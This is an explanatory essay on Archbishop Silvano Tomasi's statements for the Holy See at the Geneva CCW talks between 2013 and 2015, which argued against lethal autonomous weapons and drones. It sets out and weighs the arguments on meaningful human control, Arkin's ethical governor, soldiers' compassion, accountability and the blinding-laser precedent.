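# Archbishop Silvano Tomasi and the Holy See's case against lethal autonomous weapons

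## Tomasi, the Geneva weapons talks and the November 2013 statement on drones

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, was one of the first to ask for a ban. Its representative in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Maria Tomasi, presented its case in statements between November 2013 and April 2015. Their central claim is that a machine must not decide whether a human being lives or dies, however well it performs. Tomasi spoke for a delegation, so the statements give the Holy See's arguments, not necessarily his private views.

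Governments still disagree about exactly which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, emphasizes two "critical functions", selecting a target and engaging it. By that test an ordinary armed drone is not a LAWS. It may fly itself for hours, but a remote operator decides to fire, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. Tomasi's first statement on LAWS is nevertheless mostly about drones, and its best argument is based on them.

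### The Holy See in Geneva

Tomasi studied migration before he worked on weapons policy. Born in northern Italy in 1940, he joined the Scalabrinians, a religious congregation that works with migrants, and became a priest in 1965. He took a doctorate in sociology at Fordham University in New York and was founding director of the Center for Migration Studies. From 1996 he was papal ambassador to Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Holy See Press Office's biography, *TOMASI Card. Silvano Maria, C.S*, dates his Geneva post from 10 June 2003 to 13 February 2016. Pope Francis made him a cardinal on 28 November 2020.

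Tomasi was the Holy See's permanent observer to the UN in Geneva, a role roughly like an ambassador's. The Holy See is not a UN member state, but it signs treaties as states do, and it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the talks on autonomous weapons take place. In 2013 it spoke as one of the CCW's 117 parties, a count given in Just Security's *Introduction to the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones*. Unlike most of the others, it has no army, so it gives up nothing when it renounces a weapon. This leaves it free to speak, but it also gives military powers an easy reason to discount what it says.

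The speeches carry Tomasi's name and don't list a drafter. His mission did have a specialist, Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, its attaché for disarmament and security affairs. He presented the November 2013 text to American readers and explained what the delegation had meant by it.

The CCW is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Catholic Review lists land mines, blinding lasers and incendiary devices among them. The protocols belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armies fight, regardless of who started the war. Arguments about LAWS constantly involve two IHL rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction means that attackers may aim at combatants and military objects but not at civilians. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Applying proportionality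 means weighing two things that have no common unit, which is why people doubt that a program could do it.

Before 2013 Tomasi's disarmament work had mostly concerned cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which lie unexploded for years. In June 2006 he repeated the Holy See's call for a moratorium on them, in *U.N. Meeting on Excessive Conventional Weapons*. That September he told the CCW's expert group that he had heard no convincing evidence for their legitimacy. He added that "all arms are called legitimate before being prohibited or regulated", in the translation by VIS (2006), the Vatican's news service. The remark is true but is weak evidence against cluster munitions, since it applies equally to weapons that states have never banned. It does, however, put the burden of proof on the government that wants to keep the weapon. According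 to World Mission's *Holy See Denounces The Use Of Cluster Bombs*, he accepted a period of transition, provided it led to total prohibition.

A group of willing states, whose core included Norway and the Holy See, negotiated the ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, as a separate convention completed in Dublin in May 2008. At the opening of the Dublin conference, Tomasi (2008), in *Address of H.E. Msgr. Silvano Maria Tomasi*, granted that states have a right to defend their people, but called security that relies only on arms "ephemeral and an illusion". At the close eleven days later, he recalled that nobody could be sure of success when a handful of states began. The Holy See signed and ratified the convention on the same day in December, as a political signal. VIS (2008) also reports that the Holy See appealed on that occasion to the producers and exporters of cluster munitions to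 join. Willing states can move fast by negotiating on their own, but the states with the largest stocks are then under no obligation to follow.

At the CCW's annual meeting on 15 November 2012, Tomasi discussed the use of bombs, mortars and rockets in towns (Tomasi 2012, *Statement of Archbishop Tomasi on Conventional Weapons*). He argued that an attack can formally satisfy proportionality and still be unacceptable by current standards of human dignity and human rights. His one legal support was the Kupreškić case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, from which he drew the idea that attacks in a grey zone of legality may become illicit through their cumulative effect on civilians. Beyond that, he did not say who decides when a lawful attack becomes unacceptable. He also complained, as he would about drones a year later, that states do not systematically count civilian victims and seldom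 publish the figures when they do.

### How the subject reached the CCW

Autonomous weapons first came before governments as a human rights question. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His report on "lethal autonomous robotics" is dated 9 April 2013, as Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* notes. According to Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, Heyns recommended that each state declare a national moratorium, commit itself to IHL and human rights law in all its work on robotic weapons, be open about how it reviews new weapons, and join an international debate.

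Presenting the report on 30 May, he said that such machines might save lives, including on the opposing side, by being more precise and discerning in their targeting, according to UN Geneva (2013). He also said that repressive governments might turn them on opponents at home. But he said the most important question was whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, because if it is, no level of technical competence can justify deploying them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) quoted his words on this back to the Council. The Holy See would later also put the moral question ahead of the one about performance.

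The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations then coordinated by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had launched in London a few days before Heyns's report went online. It welcomed his moratorium as a first step towards a comprehensive ban.

About two dozen states commented on the report that day, the first time governments had debated autonomous weapons in an international forum. Pakistan asked for a prohibition, and only the United Kingdom openly opposed one. The United States said the issue was not new, because certain missiles with an autonomous mode had been in service for decades. The European Union thought arms control bodies were a better place to discuss the subject, and Brazil and France suggested the CCW. Neither UN Geneva nor Wareham lists the Holy See among the speakers in the debate, though it sent someone to the campaign's side event two days earlier.

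Moving the subject to the CCW brought in diplomats who knew about weapons. It also narrowed the discussion, because the CCW deals with the conduct of war, and Heyns's worry about governments using such machines against their own citizens falls under human rights law. France, which chaired the CCW that year, drafted a mandate for talks and presented it to the annual meeting of the parties on 14 and 15 November 2013.

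### The statement of 14 November

In his speech on the first day, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) began by saying that drones and autonomous weapons are distinct but have much the same humanitarian implications. He said the most critical problem was that machines programmed in advance cannot make "moral judgments over life and death". He supported the French proposal, which he described as a mandate "to start thinking", and asked that the talks draw on human rights law as well as IHL. He did not ask for a ban, and went no further than "great caution" about any trend towards automating war. Human Rights Watch (2020), in a survey of national positions, dates the Holy See's call for prohibition from May 2014.

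After that opening he turned to drones. Abi Ghanem later explained that the statement dealt "exclusively" with drones because autonomous weapons would have their own working group in 2014. Drones "already kill", he said, and he did not want the UN to put them aside while it discussed weapons of the future. Tomasi also recalled the speech as an expression of concern about drones in a May 2014 text printed in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). "Exclusively" is a little too strong, given the opening and a later passage on automated systems. According to Just Security, the speech was the Holy See's first public statement on armed drones. Just Security took it as a sign that diplomats were growing readier to criticise American targeted killings in public, though the speech names no country.

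Tomasi's argument about the secrecy of drone strikes is stronger than his claim about civilian casualties. He said that "credible sources" report many such casualties, but he named no source and gave no number, and he conceded that the precise effect on civilians is hard to assess. He blamed that difficulty partly on secrecy. If a government withholds the data about its strikes, nobody outside it can verify that it obeys the law, however many people the strikes kill.

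Tomasi also thought that because drones put no crew at risk and have a reputation for precision, commanders might be readier to order strikes that endanger civilians. The worry makes sense even if each strike is more accurate than the alternative, because the total harm also depends on how many strikes there are and how doubtful the targets are. He raised this as a possibility and gave no evidence that it had happened. He also touched on accountability and whether low-risk war is easier to start, and warned that once the technology had spread, no one would be held to stricter standards than those the first users of drones had set.

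### When human approval is hollow

The passage most useful to the later debate comes between these points, where Tomasi distinguished a person from a program. He said that life-and-death decisions are a heavy burden for human beings, but that humans can reason morally, whereas an automated system relies on its programming and has no innate capacity to tell right from wrong. Stated so briefly, this is more an assertion than an argument, and it describes software that follows written rules better than software that learns from examples.

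Tomasi then said that even a drone with a human in the loop has "the potential for removing the essential human component from the process". He said the people who decide should be trained and well informed, and should have reasonable and sufficient time to reach a sound ethical decision.

The thought behind this is presumably that if human decisions matter here because people can reason morally, then people must actually do that reasoning, which requires facts, skill and time. Software might mark a figure on a screen as hostile and give the operator five seconds to accept or refuse, without showing the data behind the mark. If the operator accepts, the attack satisfies a rule that requires human approval of every attack, even though nobody has made a moral judgment.

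Heyns had made a different distinction that May. According to his press release, as reproduced by Lawfare, drones "still have a 'human in the loop' who takes the decision", while in autonomous robots on-board computers decide whom to target. The two positions are compatible, since Heyns was describing who decides and Tomasi was asking what deciding requires. But a manufacturer could easily get round a treaty based on Heyns's sentence alone by adding a button for a human to press.

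An air force can correct poor training and short deadlines, so Tomasi's argument supports reforming drone operations but gives no reason to abolish them, though he did not ask for abolition. He also did not specify how much time is reasonable, and a gunner under fire may have less than any drone crew. He said only that remote operators "have not necessarily been given" the training or time they need, and he cited no evidence for this.

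### The burnout figure

He did cite "a study" on the harm to the operators themselves. He said it showed that nearly 30 percent of drone pilots experience what the military calls burnout and defines as "an existential crisis". The wording closely follows KAZU's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011), a National Public Radio story on a survey that the US Air Force had commissioned. The number is right, as 29 percent of the pilots surveyed said that they were burned out, but the definition is wrong because the figure was about exhaustion. Colonel Kent McDonald, a co-author of the study, used "existential crisis" to describe what happens to crew members who have to kill someone or watch it happen, and who then rethink parts of their lives. His phrase was attached to the burnout figure somewhere between the radio story and the speech.

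Researchers at the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed more than 800 pilots and sensor operators between 2009 and 2011 and linked the symptoms more often to long, erratic schedules than to exposure to combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress*. (The Los Angeles Times' *Stress of combat reaches drone crews* (2012) puts the sample at 900.) Colonel Hernando Ortega, an Air Force surgeon, told The Christian Science Monitor for *Drone pilots* that shift work and schedule changes were the top causes of stress. He also described an "existential conflict" in some pilots, who went over their decisions afterwards and wondered whether they had been right. Some pilots did feel moral strain, but the 29 percent figure is not a measure of it.

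Oddly, the corrected finding supports Tomasi's stronger argument. The Christian Science Monitor reports that some military officials wanted to end unnecessary overnight shifts because these might impair the pilots' judgment. An exhausted operator at three in the morning is a fair example of a human in the loop who may not be able to exercise the judgment the role requires. The evidence on time and information is less favorable to him. The same radio story describes crews who watched one piece of ground for days or even months, and saw people with their families, before being ordered to shoot. Such long observation doesn't show that crews had time to deliberate once the order arrived, but it counts against a general claim that remote operators decide in haste.

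### The mandate

The parties agreed at that November meeting to France's proposal for an informal meeting of experts on LAWS in 2014, again chaired by France and with no mandate to negotiate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked the parties for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, but it also backed the mandate, according to its *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 14-15 November* (2013). Abi Ghanem called the decision "a very positive development". Tomasi was less enthusiastic when the experts met on 13 May 2014. He commended the chair for good preparation, "even if the mandate is simply to discuss in an informal setting" how new technologies might affect war.

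## The May 2014 statement: why machines should not decide who dies

Tomasi built the rest of that speech around whether machines with sophisticated algorithms, able to comply with IHL on the battlefield, could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death". "The answer is no", he said, according to the full text in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014).

Tomasi made two arguments in the speech, and only one depends on how well the machines perform. His question about machines that obey the law raises an objection that applies even if they would not shoot the wrong people. He also argued that to comply with IHL, autonomous weapons would need human qualities "that they inherently lack", and that telling a combatant from a civilian in the heat of war is more than a technical matter of programming.

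The argument about performance had support among engineers. According to Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey told the same meeting that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a weapon to respect distinction, and that proportionality was also out of reach. But Sharkey was talking about the foreseeable future. Tomasi's "inherently" rules out success for ever, and he gave no reason for going that far. Mauri calls this kind of argument the "technological objection" and points out that it no longer applies once machines perform as well as people. It was also the part of Tomasi's statement that reached Catholic newspapers. Wooden (2014), in *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems*, reported him saying that automated weapons would never comply with human rights law, however sophisticated their programming.

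His other argument would still apply if the technology improved. He said that technical compliance with distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because no human being would have taken a meaningful part in the decision to kill.

The obvious objection is that machines don't decide anything. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, warned the delegates that afternoon not to anthropomorphize machines, and the US delegation said that a weapon only matches what it senses against criteria that people have set. Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that when an autonomous weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill", namely whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would target. If Heller is right, machines never replace humans in the decision to kill, which is the replacement Tomasi was asking about.

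Heller shows that somebody made a decision, but only about a category. A commander who releases such a weapon decides that anyone who fits a certain description inside a certain area may die, but nobody decides about the particular man at the bridge. Christof Heyns, whom Heller quotes, wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time, and Tomasi seems to have wanted the same thing when he demanded human intervention in decisions about life and death.

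That reply would also count against artillery, which the Holy See was not asking anyone to outlaw, since a crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider particular people either. The best answer is probably that the officer who orders the barrage has chosen a place and a moment, and others can ask what he knew about both. When a weapon waits for its sensors to find a match, the officer doesn't choose the moment, and often doesn't choose the place. The difference is therefore one of degree, and the same objection would apply to landmines.

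### Arkin's ethical governor

Tomasi said that programming an "ethical governor" into a weapon would not solve the problem. The phrase comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who debated Sharkey at the meeting a few hours later. The governor is software that sits between a robot's control system and its weapons and blocks unlawful attacks. Arkin borrowed the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

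When the control system proposes an attack, the governor turns the sensor data into simple statements, for example that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence, or that the target is close to a hospital. It then checks these statements against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. Most of the prohibitions come from the law of war, such as the rule against attacking cultural buildings, and the obligations come from the orders for that mission. The robot may fire only if the attack would break no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it.

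The software checks proportionality last. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would disable the target with the least estimated damage. If that damage is still too great given the target's military importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is suitable, the robot does not fire.

The design assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately, which critics consider the hardest part of distinction. Someone also has to tell the robot how much damage a given target justifies. Arkin is open about how early the work is. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes "baby-steps" and a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation.

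Tomasi objected more broadly that moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms". The Holy See's mission made a more specific argument in an April 2015 ethics paper, which appears in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2021). The mission argued that people who want to build "moral machines" often choose a utilitarian ethics, because a computer can maximize a sum, and that they then have to put a number on the value of a person. This is a fair criticism of Arkin's damage estimates, but it doesn't apply to his prohibitions, which forbid an attack no matter how much good it might do.

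### Are soldiers averse to killing?

Tomasi wanted a human being to decide who dies because the decision calls for compassion and insight. He admitted that people apply these qualities imperfectly in war, but said the qualities are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He also said that studies of soldiers' experiences support the view that humans are "innately averse to taking life", and that this aversion can appear in moments of compassion.

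He named no study. The best-known source for the idea is S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian of the Second World War. According to American Heritage, Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* that no more than a fifth of the American infantrymen in any action, and often as few as 15 percent, fired at an enemy. Dave Grossman, a retired lieutenant colonel, later revived the claim in *On Killing* and used it as his main historical evidence that people have an inborn resistance to killing.

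The evidence is weak. Marshall said he got the figure from interviews with soldiers, but he left no records of them, according to *Against A Noble Lie*, a blog review of a book by the Canadian historian Robert Engen. Engen used questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in within a few weeks of leaving combat. He found that the vast majority of Canadian infantrymen took part in firefights and shot back, according to The Chronicle Herald's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*. The officers may have flattered their own men or not seen who was firing. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, concluded only that it is premature to extend Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers he wrote about. Engen (2012), in *Killing for their Country*, was blunter and found little support in evolutionary biology, psychology or military history for an innate resistance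 to killing.

Even if Marshall's figure were right, it wouldn't measure compassion. A soldier may hold his fire because he is terrified, can't see anyone to shoot at, or doesn't want to give away his position.

Tomasi could have left the claim out, because his argument needs only the much weaker premise that soldiers sometimes spare people for reasons that aren't in their orders. Few would deny that, but the argument would then depend on how often soldiers do so and how often their feelings lead them to kill instead.

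### The case for machines without fear

Arkin begins with the other feelings soldiers have in war. He lists reasons why they commit war crimes, including revenge after heavy losses, poor training, contempt for the enemy, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. He also quotes Grossman, from the same book, on how repulsive atrocity is. He thinks modern war puts young people into conditions that no human being was designed for, and that it is unreasonable to expect all of them to keep strictly to the law there.

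A robot need not protect itself, so when it can't identify the person in front of it, it can wait, even if it is destroyed as a result. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may feel unable to wait. Engineers can build robots without anger or panic. Arkin believes robots can also avoid a mistake that people make under stress, when they fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this mistake led the American warship Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report the soldiers' crimes.

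He would require robots to do better than human soldiers, a standard far short of perfection. If they met it, he argues, fewer civilians would die and there might even be a moral duty to use them. He expected this to come "not soon and not easily" and wanted a moratorium on deployment in the meantime, but he thought a ban premature.

Several lawyers reached similar conclusions. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that a ban cannot be justified in law or policy. They say that existing law would already forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict others, and that a ban based on guesses about future technology might rule out systems that would harm fewer civilians than today's weapons do. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva told the 2014 meeting that only human beings can be inhumane, and that a computer will not commit rape. Israel's delegation thought that autonomous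 weapons might comply with the law better because they would be predictable and unemotional. Some defenders of the weapons do not rest their case on consequences. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that using them can be permissible under the principles of just war theory, which does not simply add up harms and benefits.

Heller thinks the appeal to compassion fails for three reasons: compassion is irrelevant to whether an attack is legal, stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good, and compassion itself sometimes leads to bad results. Wilson, a law lecturer writing on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, disagrees about emotion in general. She considers it indispensable to flexible moral reasoning and self-control. If she is right, a machine built without anger may also lack part of what makes good judgment possible.

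The weakness in Arkin's case is that commanders may order atrocities. Heather Roff, speaking at the meeting for a group of academics who favor arms control for robots, replied to Sassòli that rape is often state policy. Belarus's delegation worried about a government that programs its weapons to kill every adult in an enemy country. Some soldiers refuse such orders, but a robot with a governor will refuse only as long as the people in charge of the software leave the prohibitions in place. Fear and revenge explain many atrocities, but Arkin's robots would be very obedient, and obedience is the bigger danger when governments plan the atrocities.

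### Levinas and the well-trained soldier

In its April 2015 ethics paper, the Holy See answered the argument about vengeful soldiers. It accepted that combatants can lose their reason and commit terrible abuses. But it called it "demonstrable", without giving a demonstration, that an officer or soldier who has serious legal training and is sensitive to human values can do a great deal to reduce the barbarity of war. The claim is plausible, but it compares the best soldiers with machines that have no empathy, whereas Arkin compares soldiers as they are with machines that don't yet exist. Settling the matter would require evidence of how the soldiers and machines that armies can really get behave in the same situations, and neither side had it.

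The paper's deeper point comes from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that moral responsibility begins when we meet another person face to face, because the other's face makes a demand on us before we have worked out any rule. The paper concludes from this that people on the battlefield can be touched by an enemy's suffering, and that their presence sometimes allows dialogue to resume. Armed machines, it says, "are like psychopaths". In the speech that Vatican Radio (2015) printed, Tomasi kept the appeal to Levinas but left out the comparison to psychopaths and the reply about training.

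Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a war in which most killing happens face to face, though wars stopped being fought that way long ago. This is a serious problem for an argument based on Levinas. Bomber crews already kill people without seeing their faces. Drone crews may watch people for weeks, so if the test is whether attackers see the faces of those they kill, the drones that Tomasi had criticized in 2013 are rather less objectionable than howitzers.

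The mission also foresaw that engineers might program a robot to detect distress and act as if it cared. It replied that reacting to signs of misery is not empathy, which means being "profoundly touched oneself" by another's misery. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* defends the contrary view, that a weapon respects people's dignity if it acts just as a responsible combatant would. A robot that held its fire whenever a good soldier would have done so would spare everyone the soldier would have spared. The Holy See would still find something wrong with the deaths of those it killed, and no laboratory or battlefield result could settle whether the Holy See is right.

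### Mercy that the law does not require

Mauri, who is sympathetic to the Holy See, finds a legal gap in the argument. IHL protects an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and Arkin's software has a step for this, in which the robot signals friendly forces to take a prisoner. But the law does not oblige anyone, human or machine, to spare a lawful target. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing his shirt may shoot him or, out of mercy, let him live. If a robot kills the soldier, its owners have broken no rule. Mauri concludes that the appeal to mercy has moral weight at best.

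This limited what Tomasi could achieve at a meeting of lawyers and arms control diplomats. He could not show that using a machine without mercy breaks existing law, so he had to persuade states to make new law or to read moral standards into the law they had. The Holy See later tried the second approach with the Martens Clause, the treaty provision on humanity and public conscience. Asking for new law on moral grounds is legitimate, but an army could meet part of the concern without a treaty by giving its robots stricter rules than IHL. A rule against firing at soldiers who are unarmed and at rest, for example, would spare the man with the shirt even if nobody felt anything for him.

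### Easier wars and copied weapons

Tomasi also made arguments that don't depend on what goes on inside a soldier or a machine. He accepted that a state may legitimately try to reduce the risk to its own forces. But leaders face less political pressure at home over a war with "no casualties or tales of horror from one side", so they have less reason to avoid starting one.

Heller rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, but he is most persuaded by the objection that they would make war easier, and thinks critics understate it. Voters also dislike wars that kill many foreign civilians, so weapons that spared civilians would make war easier still. Tomasi's argument would therefore get stronger as Arkin's robots got better at sparing civilians. At the 2014 meeting Nils Melzer, a lawyer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, replied that states already have a duty to settle their disputes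 peacefully and are unlikely to delegate the decision to use force. But Tomasi was worried that the politicians who still made that decision would go to war more readily.

But as Heller says, most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, and Tomasi had already raised the worry about drones. Autonomy adds scale. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that a single Predator drone takes at least 55 people to operate, and they expect this burden to push armed forces towards autonomy. An air force that no longer needed those people could fight in more places at once.

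Tomasi then responded to the excuse that "if we don't develop this technology, someone else will". He said smaller states and armed groups probably couldn't develop complex autonomous weapons, but could copy them once larger states had done the work. The weapons would then spread permanently, and the inventor would have gained only a temporary advantage, as had happened "from crossbows to drones". This shows why everyone might end up worse off, but not that any one government would gain by holding back alone, since its rivals may go ahead regardless. It therefore supports a treaty that binds the rivals too.

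The crossbow is an awkward example for a papal diplomat. Tomasi didn't mention that a church council under Pope Innocent II banned it in 1139. Arkin cites the ban as a warning that such prohibitions fail. Mauri adds that the reasons for the ban were not purely humanitarian, because crossbows let peasants with little training shoot down knights.

Events have roughly followed Tomasi's prediction, though cheap machines have mattered more than he suggested. The 2015 ethics paper corrected him by warning that terrorists could arm inexpensive civilian robots. Heller reports that by 2023 Russia and Ukraine were both using drones that can attack without human intervention. A person normally supervises the targeting, so it was unclear whether either side had let the drones attack on their own.

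### The blinding-laser precedent

Tomasi's last practical argument was that states should act before the technology spreads, as they had with blinding lasers. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Many delegations cited it in May 2014. Ecuador called it an "excellent example", and the chair, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, reminded the meeting that the CCW had discussed other weapons before they were operational.

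The precedent shows that the CCW can act early and that governments need not wait for victims. Under the same consensus rule, the treaty once produced a ban on a weapon that armies were not yet relying on.

The laser protocol is a poor guide to how hard the next ban would be. It forbids a narrow class of weapons, defined by the injury they are designed to cause, and still allows the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The Red Cross told the meeting that there is no clear line between automated and autonomous systems, and missile defenses such as Patriot and Phalanx had worked with little human input for years. Inspectors can examine a laser, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and an update could change that overnight.

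Armies also have more to lose this time. Schmitt and Thurnher expect autonomous weapons to react faster than people can and to keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link, and a state that feared falling behind would be reluctant to give up these advantages. The Czech delegation expected research to be hard to prohibit because so much of it overlaps with civilian robotics.

### Working with the Campaign

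The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted the same early action, and the Holy See worked with it. According to the introduction to the Holy See's documents in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation volume, the mission in Geneva was involved "from the beginning" with the Campaign, the Red Cross and some partner states in proposing a strong mandate to negotiate a ban. This account may project the mission's later support for a ban onto 2013, when Tomasi had not yet asked for one. The Campaign later republished the whole volume on its website.

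The Campaign's 16 September 2014 report on the May meeting appears to be its first to list the Holy See among the states seeking a ban. Of the 87 countries taking part, Wareham names five that sought one: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

Tomasi's speech does not contain the words "ban" or "prohibit". He said that humans must not be taken out of the loop and that it was "imperative to act", and he offered as a model a protocol that bans a weapon. The Campaign's reading was reasonable, but a cautious diplomat could have denied it. In April 2015 Tomasi removed the doubt by calling it "wise to prohibit" lethal systems that escape effective human control.

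## The April 2015 statement and ethics paper: judgment, responsibility and control

The informal talks continued after the May 2014 meeting only because the CCW's parties renewed the mandate. Tomasi (2014) had asked them to do so on 13 November 2014, in *Statement of the Holy See*, and to preserve "an official trace" of the statements, documents and debates. He hoped that deeper reflection would eventually lead the parties to decide on measures. The Holy See had good reason to want a written record, since it had little bargaining power beyond its arguments.

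Tomasi got the renewal he had sought, but only part of the record. The parties agreed to hold five more days of informal talks in April 2015 and asked the chair to report on them under his personal responsibility, according to *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Wareham reports that the chair, Michael Biontino of Germany, produced a 27-page report, but a personal report does not commit any government. Tomasi had also urged the CCW to take up armed drones, without success. Russia's delegation told the April meeting that states had agreed the year before to leave drones out.

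On 16 April, in a session on ethics and human rights, Tomasi read a statement abridged from a ten-page paper, "The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Ethical Questions", which his mission distributed. In both texts the Holy See repeated that IHL alone is not enough. In the paper's last sentence, the mission also contemplated a ban on research into the weapons, which Tomasi left out of his statement.

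### Dominique Lambert's part

The paper carries the mission's name and no individual's. The most likely outside contributor is Dominique Lambert. He is a Belgian philosopher of science with doctorates in physics and philosophy, according to the University of Namur's *Dominique Lambert*. His chapter in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation volume, which Mauri dates to 2017, covers much of the same material. Both texts discuss Aristotle on prudence, financial programs that ignore rare disasters, and commanders who blame malfunctions. Both also use the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea of the judge as someone who humanizes the law.

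The overlap shows a connection but not who borrowed from whom. Lambert may have drafted these passages for the mission in 2015, or he may have reused the mission's work two years later. In *Il faut maintenir l'humain au cœur des technologies*, an interview with Hayois (2020), he said that he did his research on military robots partly with members of the mission, but he didn't mention the paper. His university profile lists no post with the Holy See. The connection has lasted. According to UNIVERSEH's *New publication · Outer Space and Humanity at a Crossroads*, the mission invited him to Geneva in February 2026 to speak about the ethics of outer space. He probably contributed to the 2015 paper, but nothing proves that he wrote it. His chapter is useful either way because in it he answers objections that the mission had left open.

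### Keeping a rule by breaking it

The paper uses "prudence" as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas did, to mean the virtue of applying general knowledge well to a particular situation, rather than caution. The mission argued that a machine cannot have this virtue.

Whoever decides whether an attack is lawful or right has to interpret what the rule is for and which facts about the people and the place matter to it. The mission compared this to the work of a judge, who has to deal with gaps in the law, conflicting rules and terms that are too vague. It denied that deontic logic, the formal logic of duties and permissions, could do that work. It added that a good decision sometimes breaks the letter of a rule to save its spirit, and asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

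Suppose an army forbids its troops to fire within 500 metres of a hospital, and gunmen get into the car park and start shooting patients. A machine that only checks distances will not fire, and the patients will die, whereas a soldier will fire at the gunmen if he or she understands that the rule exists to protect patients.

A programmer could add an exception for gunmen who attack patients, but the next case will need another, and nobody can list them all in advance. This is a good argument against software made of hand-written rules, such as Arkin's governor. The mission also briefly considered machines that learn. It did not see how anyone could determine which past situations such a machine should remember as a guide, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody ever could.

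The British government, which opposed new law, was just as doubtful. Wareham reports that its delegation listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before an attack. The delegation said that a robot able to answer them would need programming beyond current technology, "and beyond even that envisaged for the future".

The mission's claim that such interpretation cannot be put into a program applied to the programs of 2015, but it has not held up well since. Language models learn from vast amounts of text instead of working through a list of exceptions. Given the hospital rule and the gunmen, a 2026 model can explain the rule's purpose and why this case should be an exception, and it can do the same with cases that no programmer wrote down. This doesn't show that any army has a weapon with good judgment, because a written exchange is much easier to interpret than a drone's camera feed, with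 smoke, decoys and an enemy who wants the machine to misread him.

Lambert's chapter makes a version of the argument that is harder for advances in technology to overtake. He writes that a person can break a rule because he has perceived its meaning, and that a machine's program lacks the capacity for meaning. On this view, the model only imitates an interpreter. That may be true, but if the imitation leads to the right decision in the car park, the patients are just as safe. The remaining objection is about who makes the decision, and the mission argued that better when it turned to responsibility.

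The mission also did not address a danger of human judgment. Soldiers who set aside the letter of a rule don't always do so to serve its purpose, which is partly why armies drill them in strict rules.

### Blaming the malfunction

In May 2014 Tomasi said that autonomous weapons create an "accountability vacuum", in which no one can be held sufficiently accountable. He strengthened his case in April 2015 by retreating from this claim and accepting that overall responsibility lies with the authority that puts the machine into action. The mission's paper supports this view with a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself.

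After civilians have died, the authority can deny responsibility by blaming a bug, a design fault or scrambled communications. Lambert adds that, because the technology is complex, the defence can always ask for another expert report and drag out the trial. If commanders expect these defences to work, they have a reason to use autonomous weapons for the attacks they would least like to answer for, such as the targeted killings the mission mentioned.

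Several governments thought people could already be held responsible under existing law. According to Wareham, the British delegation described its chain of accountability and the responsibility of commanders, and saw no reason to think IHL would be inadequate. Israel's delegation said the people who develop and employ a lethal autonomous weapon must ensure that it operates within the law.

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to robots because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. But prosecutors often wouldn't need it, because a commander who releases a weapon that he knows can't distinguish soldiers from farmers has himself launched an indiscriminate attack.

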